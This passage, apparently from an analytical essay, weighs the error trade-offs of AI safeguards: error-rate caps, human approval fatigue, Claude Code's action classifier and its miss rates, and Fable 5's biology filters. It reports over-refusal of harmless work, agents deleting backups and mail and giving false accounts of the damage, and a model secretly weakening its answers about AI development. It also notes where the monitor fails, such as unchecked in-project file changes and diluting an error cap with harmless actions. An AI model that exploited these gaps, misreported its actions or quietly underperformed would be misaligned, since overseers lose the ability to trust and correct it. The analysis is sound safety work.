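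Even the strictest possible threshold, which flags none of the sample, gives enough assurance only if (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup> is no more than the chosen limit on the chance of breaking the cap. This sets a minimum sample size. The table uses a limit of 5%. Its first row comes from Tong and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Cap on the false positive rate | Legitimate items needed |
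|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A cap of 5% is far too loose for account bans or file deletion. Stricter caps need many more examples that someone has correctly judged to be legitimate. The guarantee also assumes that future items resemble the sample, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. That is doubtful for a classifier in a war, and more so for an agent, which may do something no one has tested. An agent could also stay under a cap on its error rate by taking many harmless actions to dilute its mistakes.

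A cap on the number of actions is cruder but harder to get around. If the mailbox owner let the agent delete at most 50 messages without asking, the careful plan, which deletes 46, would go ahead, but both broad deletions would stop almost at once. The cap would not protect any particular message, so the agent could still delete the 50 that mattered most.

### Asking a person

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change, like a moderation system that sends nearly every case to human review. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and many users seem to do so by reflex.

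Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a practice environment where their own code was not at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue. Users paid much more attention when Claude asked them to approve a whole plan, and they rejected 39% of plans. Asking a few important questions may therefore protect people better than asking hundreds of small ones.

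The classifier replaces most of these requests, and its reported errors include both wrong blocks and wrong approvals. A fast filter in the classifier blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter blocked.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 809 wrong blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worth having unless missing a dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. After a wrong block, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so 780 wrong blocks may well be less bad than one deleted branch, and are probably less bad than the loss of a company's database. Anthropic still recommends that people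 review high-stakes changes themselves.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An outside test produced much worse results on cases designed to be hard, in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). Some of the misses were changes to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check because users can normally reverse them. It still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check.

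### Undoing, testing and counting

All these errors do less harm when the agent's actions can be reversed, just as a spam filter's errors do less harm when it moves messages to a folder instead of deleting them. A coding agent, for instance, can work in a copy of the code until the user accepts its changes. This protects the user only if the agent can't also destroy the means of recovery, as one did with PocketOS's backup. It doesn't help with leaked passwords, because a leak can't be undone.

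Staged rollout, as in HMRC's second attempt, limits the damage from errors that nobody predicted. But Yue had tested her agent on a smaller inbox for weeks without trouble, and it failed only on an inbox large enough to trigger compression. A trial therefore needs to include the conditions most likely to break the agent, such as very long sessions and folders full of links to other places.

Random audits can find errors that users don't notice, as they can with declined purchases. An agent's owner could have people inspect a random sample of sessions, including those with no complaint. Audits work better for frequent small errors than for rare serious ones. If one session in 1,000 ends with a serious wrong deletion, a check of 300 sessions has only about a 26% chance of including one.

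The sample must also be random. Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. People who chose manual approval may also have been doing different kinds of work from those who chose the classifier.

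Someone other than the agent or the team judged on the agent's output should count wrong actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that agents often stayed unaware of the damage they had done or gave false accounts of it. Instead of relying on the agents' reports, Qu and colleagues logged every command and compared the files before and after each run. A company could do the same and give the logs to a separate team.

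An independent test can also measure only one kind of error. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence of fewer misses, but Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless actions the stronger classifier blocked. A team that counted only wrong actions would have the opposite problem, because an agent that did nothing would score best.

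### Safety filters on AI models

AI companies also filter what people ask their models to do. A missed dangerous request may help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, while a wrong refusal turns away a student or an engineer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately accepted many wrong refusals and blocked almost all requests about biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters still block.

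Anthropic said at launch that its filters were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and wrong blocks, and biologists could be blocked far more often than the average user. If 3% of sessions concerned biology, a filter could block all of them and still be triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

In a small outside test, the pseudonymous author seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43 (36%). It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older Anthropic model answered all 120. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters reduced Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Exam questions are not typical of what people ask, so neither result measures how often the filters wrongly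 refuse requests in daily use.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the original choice on the grounds that misuse of biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic also reduced the harm from each wrong refusal by passing the request to a weaker model instead of rejecting it. These were good reasons for a wide margin, at least while the company was working to narrow it.

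In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. If none of the requests the filter stopped diverting were harmful, at least that share of the original blocks had been wrong. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no miss rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection. The filter on a later model, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though Anthropic says it still blocks some harmless ones on purpose.

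Under one of Fable 5's restrictions, the model would give weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user, Fortune (2026) reported. As with Instagram's hidden comments, few users would have known to complain. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made these interventions visible, according to Willison.

Users of other filters complain of similar errors. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes reports that Google's Gemini app refused harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to another format. It also cites a tester who found that the same filters let explicit images through. If both reports are right, changing the threshold would not be enough, and Google needs a better classifier.

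Security work produces some of the strongest complaints because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. According to SC Media, one researcher said that even asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" set off the filter. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how a filter stopped Claude Code during security work after it had found a flaw in the engineer's own product. Anthropic offers exemptions, but techtipsy objects that applicants must wait several days and hand over identity documents, and may still be refused.

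techtipsy adds that criminals simply use open models with their safeguards removed. That objection bears directly on the cost of a miss, which should include only the extra harm that the model's help makes possible. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking the request prevents little harm and may leave a defender's flaw unrepaired. The objection is much weaker in biology if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else.
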